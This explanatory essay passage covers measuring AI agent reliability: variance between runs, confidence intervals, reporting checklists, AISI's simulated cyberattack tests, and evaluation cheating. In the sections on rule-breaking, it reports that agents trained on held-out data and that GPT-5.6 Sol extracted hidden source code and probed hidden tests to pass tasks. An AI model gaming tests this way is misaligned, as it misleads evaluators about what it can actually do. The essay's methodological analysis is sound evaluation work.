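Reliability needs separate measurement because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would not need it, since it would succeed every time. Developers also keep making harder benchmarks as the models improve.

The formula supports both sides. If an agent's overall success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At a success rate of 99%, consistency is at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little. At 60%, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so the success rate gives almost no information about it.

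The strongest support for the objection comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests how fast agents can use a computer. OpenAI's Astra, a newer model than any in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, attempted 50 tasks five times each at its low effort setting. On 48 of them, it got the same score in all five runs. It fully succeeded in 87.2% of runs and solved 88.0% of tasks at least once. These figures imply that it solved either 84% or 86% of the tasks in all five runs.

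On harder tasks, the same model was much less steady. In *ChiProgramBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 27.8% of tasks in both attempts, and its two scores on the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points. When the agents knew what the circuit was meant to do, the difference fell to 11.0 points. A reliability score therefore applies to an agent on a particular set of tasks, and a strong model that is steady on easy tasks may be less steady on hard ones.

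Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in reliability. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, reports overall success rates of 58.9% for qwen3.7-max and 59.4% for gemini-3.5-flash. But qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks, while gemini-3.5-flash did so on only 42.5%.

The cockpit failures suggest that more knowledge may not be enough, because the agents often left out steps they were able to carry out. When an agent left out a required step in a failed run, *AeroCopilotBench* checked whether the same model had carried out that step in either of its other two runs of the same task. Ten of the 12 models had done so in more than half of these cases.

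### How far scores move between runs

Averaging a benchmark score over many tasks cancels out some of the variation between runs, but enough can remain to change a ranking. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a real problem in a software project and automated tests check the result. Six agents ran the benchmark ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

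An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs one picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be just noise.

According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the study's power analysis gives about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1. These counts fit the planning formula used earlier to compare two policies, which simplifies to this when both agents' scores vary equally:

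runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs amount to 18,000 attempts per agent. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same gains would take 16 and 64 runs.

A team that uses an agent for one job doesn't have 500 tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied that situation by asking coding agents to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the original program scored 0.715.

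They paired each of three agents (here meaning the harness alone) with each of two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under the same settings. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing, 0.0107. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation between runs came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

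If an evaluator compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the worse agent would appear better 28% to 44% of the time. By the approximation above, telling the two apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. A larger model clearly improved the average, but it would still do worse than the smaller one in 28% of single-run comparisons.

A few attempts are still useful for getting a good program. Keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. But the evaluator has to check the candidates first, because choosing by score alone would often select a program from a run that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the records meant for checking the program, and these ten included the seven highest scores.

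Averages can also hide variation in yes-or-no decisions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents the same financial data three times and asked whether the returns were predictable. For the three stronger models, two runs on identical data disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. Under otherwise equal conditions, differences between repeated runs accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance in a single decision, and differences in the data accounted for the rest. Someone who ran the agent only once could easily mistake this run-to-run variation for a finding about the market.

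### A few unstable tasks or many

A standard deviation for the whole benchmark doesn't show which tasks are unstable. If task outcomes are independent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means that p(1 − p) averages 0.1125 across tasks, where p is the agent's chance of passing a task. The agent might pass 45% of the tasks in half of its runs and get the same result every time on the rest. Or it might pass some tasks 87% of the time and the others 13% of the time, so no task is stable. Both cases give an outcome consistency of 0.55 (arithmetic).

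Studies that report results for each task give quite different pictures:

| Study and agent | Tasks | Runs per task | Tasks with varying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun*, Astra at low effort | 50 | 5 | 4% |
| *AeroCopilotBench*, average of 12 models | 73 | 3 | 31% |
| Podivilov and colleagues, GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 50% |

Half of the scenarios that Podivilov and colleagues tested (16 of 32) had mixed results, though they describe the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points".

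In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that variation between runs is concentrated in a minority of tasks. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. Each run received a grade of pass, partial or fail, and 25.3% of the tasks got more than one grade. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of scores was 0.007 for the median task and 0.35 for the tasks whose grade changed.

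Much of that stability, however, came from the 63 of 87 tasks that the agent failed in all five runs. It passed the other 24 at least once, but only 12 of them in every run. Its results therefore varied on about 14% of all tasks, but on half of the tasks it was able to pass. An evaluator should report both shares, since a user cares most about the tasks an agent seems able to do.

In a second round of five runs on 50 of the same tasks, 23 tasks (46.0%) got more than one grade, compared with 22 of the 87 tasks in the first round. Sediqin and colleagues conclude that a verdict from five runs is itself only a sample. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, which would make the task look stable. But this should happen about equally often in both rounds, so a change in the model or its servers may also have contributed to the difference.

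The four other agents had mixed results on 18% to 28% of those 50 tasks. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, a partly different set of five agents had mixed results on 27% to 42% of tasks. The range across these studies partly reflects real differences between agents and tasks, but it also depends on the number of runs. A task that an agent passes 80% of the time has a 48% chance of showing mixed results over three runs and 67% over five.

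### What carries over from Q\*bert

Sediqin and colleagues found the same selection bias that affects searches for high-scoring policies. Tasks that passed in the original run but then varied in grade scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average in the new runs, depending on the agent. Tasks that had originally failed scored higher. The two effects nearly cancelled in the overall average, so a benchmark's total can stay steady while many individual passes fail to repeat.

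An evaluator has to repeat every task to learn whether the agent's result is stable, because one run gives only a single sample. For the Q\*bert policy, playing every start once would give the exact success rate. Restoring a saved state reproduces an agent's failure exactly only if the evaluator also controls the model's sampling, the server's arithmetic and every tool. But restarting from saved steps to find the decisive one works better for these agents than in deterministic Q\*bert, because the start doesn't determine the outcome.

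Timing also matters more for these agents, because a hosted model or a website may behave differently next year, while a copy of an Atari game will not. An evaluator who compares two agents should alternate their runs instead of finishing one agent's runs before starting the other's, and should record the dates.

Dividing a fixed number of runs between tasks and repeats involves the same trade-off as dividing them between training runs and test runs. In the 87-task study, the variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs and wants the agent's average score over many tasks of this kind. With these variances, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points for one run on each of 100 tasks and about 8.7 for five runs on each of 20 tasks, so using more tasks is better for that purpose. But a company that needs an agent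 for one job learns much more from repeating that job, because the average over other tasks can't show whether the agent will succeed at it again.

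## Reporting the success rate of a learned strategy

Readers of the Freiburg paper have to work out much of the Q\*bert result for themselves. A complete report of a success rate takes only a paragraph, but it needs nine things:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | A threshold of 10,000 points favours the steady Freiburg policy, and one of 100,000 favours the exploiting one |
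| Test conditions, including starts, noise, time limit and software version | Readers assume the rate holds for other starts too |
| Successes and runs as counts | "27%" could mean 3 of 11 or 270 of 1,000 |
| Confidence interval | Readers take a chance difference between two policies for a real one |
| Every score | A mean of 263,242 hides two groups of runs, neither of them near it |
| How the evaluator selected the policy | Readers take a lucky score for a typical one |
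| Number of training runs | Readers assume the training method usually produces such a policy |
| Retries and discarded runs | The rate goes up although the policy is no better |
| Whether the success was an exploit | Readers take a flaw in the game for skill at playing it |

Retries and discarded runs are the hardest for readers to spot. If an evaluator gave every failed run of the Freiburg policy a second try and counted the pair as one run, the expected success rate would be about 46% instead of 27%. If instead ten of the 22 failed runs froze and the evaluator discarded them as technical faults, the rate would be 8 of 20, or 40%. Discarding a run is reasonable if the computer lost power, but not if the agent caused the freeze. The evaluator should therefore set the rule for discarding runs before testing starts and report how many were removed.

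### A model report for Q\*bert

This is how a report of the Q\*bert result might read, with the gaps in the published account marked in italics:

> Of three Q\*bert policies from the Freiburg evolution strategy, the one with the highest mean score triggered a bug in 8 of 30 test runs (27%, 95% Wilson interval 14% to 44%). A run counts as a success if the game fails to advance after a completed pyramid and the score keeps rising. Each run began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, had no added noise after that, and lasted at most 25,000 decisions. Successful runs scored close to a million points and the others apparently a few thousand, but the high scores come from the bug and do not measure ordinary play. The policy is the final network of a five-hour training run, and its test scores played no part in training. The policies from the other two training runs did not trigger the bug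 in 30 test runs each. The exact success criterion, the number of idle steps in each run, the emulator version and the individual scores are unknown, as is whether the researchers repeated or discarded any test runs.

The interval is calculated from the published count. It is fairly safe to infer from the results table that this count belongs to the best of the three policies.

The exploit may also have turned up in more training runs than the table shows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs for each of five other values of the number of copies to keep, but they plot only mean scores for those policies.

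The researchers could easily have filled most of these gaps with a small table of the thirty scores and thirty idle-step counts.

### One success or a high rate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI models can carry out a long cyberattack on their own. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later checkpoint (a newer version of the same model's weights) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

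| Model | Complete attacks | 95% Wilson interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

To someone assessing whether a model can do something dangerous, the first valid success matters most, because an attacker can try again after a failure. At a true success rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which was true on the test network because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, the first failure might end the attack, so AISI limits its claim to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered.

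Failures are much weaker evidence than successes here. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

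Partial results are useful when complete successes are rare. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. On average, Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's attempts.

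The later checkpoint's success rate doubled, but the two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −12 to 60 percentage points. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the later checkpoint has the higher rate is about 90%. The Cooling Tower results also favor the later checkpoint, so it probably improved, but ten attempts with each are too few to show by how much. Reliably distinguishing 30% from 60% would take about 40 attempts with each checkpoint (arithmetic). Reports should also identify the exact version tested, because both sets of results here are labeled Mythos Preview.

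Someone who wants to *use* an agent needs different evidence. Suppose a security company wants a model to test its clients' networks. Six successes in ten attempts on one simulated network are weak evidence of how the model will do on others, and the company probably can't accept a failure rate near 40%. It needs to see a high success rate across a range of networks like its clients'.

The severity of failures also matters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a good average. They compare AI agents with other industries, where the standards are far stricter than any rate in this section. One standard for industrial safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic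 error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting the first figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure, and the second about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. Test runs can rule out a bad agent fairly quickly, but they can't provide all the evidence needed to show that an agent meets standards like these.

### When an agent breaks the rules of the test

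A success demonstrates a capability only if the agent did what the test is supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe two ways an agent can cheat. It may look up the answer, for example in an online walkthrough, or it may satisfy the automatic grader without solving the task. They searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On two common benchmarks, at least 0.3% of the records contained a success obtained by cheating. On a third, where agents had to exploit a specified software flaw, the figure was at least 4.8%, because some agents crashed the server instead.

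At such rates, the treatment of these runs usually makes little difference. It made an enormous difference when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts:

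| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Both alternative estimates lie above the top of the standard interval. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the results under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule.

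Discarding the tasks on which an agent cheated can bias its success rate. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30, and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, its rate would have been between 40% and 70%. Discarding gives the right rate only if the agent would have solved 57% of the tasks it cheated on, the same share as it solved of the rest. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, discarding them removes likely failures and inflates its success rate.

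For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. There were few to begin with. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

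NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and, if they are common, adding a check to the scoring that marks them as failures. The METR result supports this advice, because discarding many runs can leave too few of the hard tasks.

NIST also wants the rules stated clearly in the task. In one of its cyber tests, it had never told the models not to look up the answers online. An evaluator who leaves out a rule like this can't tell from the score alone whether an agent would have followed it. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

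No rule barred the Freiburg agent from using the Q\*bert bug. With the round scores used earlier, its mean is 263,000 if the exploiting runs count. If they are discarded, its mean is 4,400, below OpenAI's steady 12,775. It is best to report ordinary successes, exploits and failures separately, so that readers can decide which to count for their purpose. If success means scoring more than 10,000 points, the thirty runs apparently divide into no ordinary successes, 8 exploits and 22 failures.

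### What existing guidance recommends

Most guidance on reporting test results is about language models that answer a fixed set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks evaluators to report the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. If the questions come in related groups, the report should also give the number of groups and adjust the standard error for the grouping. In one reading test, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

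Miller calculates these errors with the usual textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues' objection to that formula applies to tests as small as AISI's. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives an interval of 2% to 58%, while the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's success rate on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, its success rate on all questions of that kind. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

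A report on Q\*bert can give the success rate for a fixed list of starts or for a larger set from which those starts are a sample. The rate for the fixed list needs no uncertainty interval if the evaluator has played every start on it. The report has to state which rate it means, or readers can't tell whether a missing interval is a mistake.

NIST also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, which NIST asks evaluators to report.

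NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a broader document that is still a draft. The draft offers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues work, responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presents their findings on agent reliability as directly relevant.

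Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, stand behind the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers several items in the checklist above:

- Run each question several times and record why you chose that number.
- Report an interval or a standard error.
- Match the figure to the purpose, such as the mean for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk.
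- State how you combined repeated attempts, since pass@k and an average over attempts measure different things.
- Keep full records of the runs, and note which settings you tried and dropped.
- Choose the settings on one set of questions and report results from another.

The network also considers preregistration good practice, which means agreeing on the method and objectives before collecting data. This protects against excluding runs after a disappointing result.

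However, the network explicitly excludes tests of agents from its scope and refers readers to other work on agent reliability, including that of Rabanser and colleagues. Its advice applies well to repeated runs of a policy, but an evaluator of a training method must also report the number of training runs, as Patterson and colleagues insist.

### When more runs are worth the cost

Each attempt on AISI's network could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts could use a billion. Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes 40 attempts per version, or up to eight billion tokens for both versions. Running that many is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision.

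Suppose a government wants to restrict any model that can complete the attack in at least 10% of attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the lower end of the interval is 11%, so more attempts would probably not change the decision. A buyer who needs a 90% success rate can also stop there, because the upper end is 60%. But a buyer who needs 50% can't decide from either 3 or 6 successes in 10. If the true rate is 60%, an evaluator would need nearly 200 attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 50% (my calculation). An evaluator who plans to stop as soon as the answer looks clear should use a sequential test.

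Shortening the attempts also saves money, but it changes the success rate. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens and expects it would have gone further with more. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it says this understates what the models can do. A tight limit is fine for comparing models, but a failure under one is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

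One way to get a more precise figure with fewer questions is to pair two models' results on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on popular tests. If the two models' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by 30% to 70% (calculated here).

Repeating each question helps less than adding new questions. In Miller's example, where the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, answering every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

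Lowering a language model's temperature to make its answers more consistent is a poor way to reduce the uncertainty in its average score. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. The variance between repeated answers disappears, but the variance between questions triples. With one answer per question, the average score is as uncertain as before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces that uncertainty. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at the new temperature.

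More test runs for Q\*bert would have added almost nothing to the total computation. Three hundred runs would have taken fewer than half the episodes of one round of the search, which could run for thousands of rounds. If the same share had succeeded, 80 in 300, the interval for the success rate would have narrowed from 14%–44% to 22%–32%.
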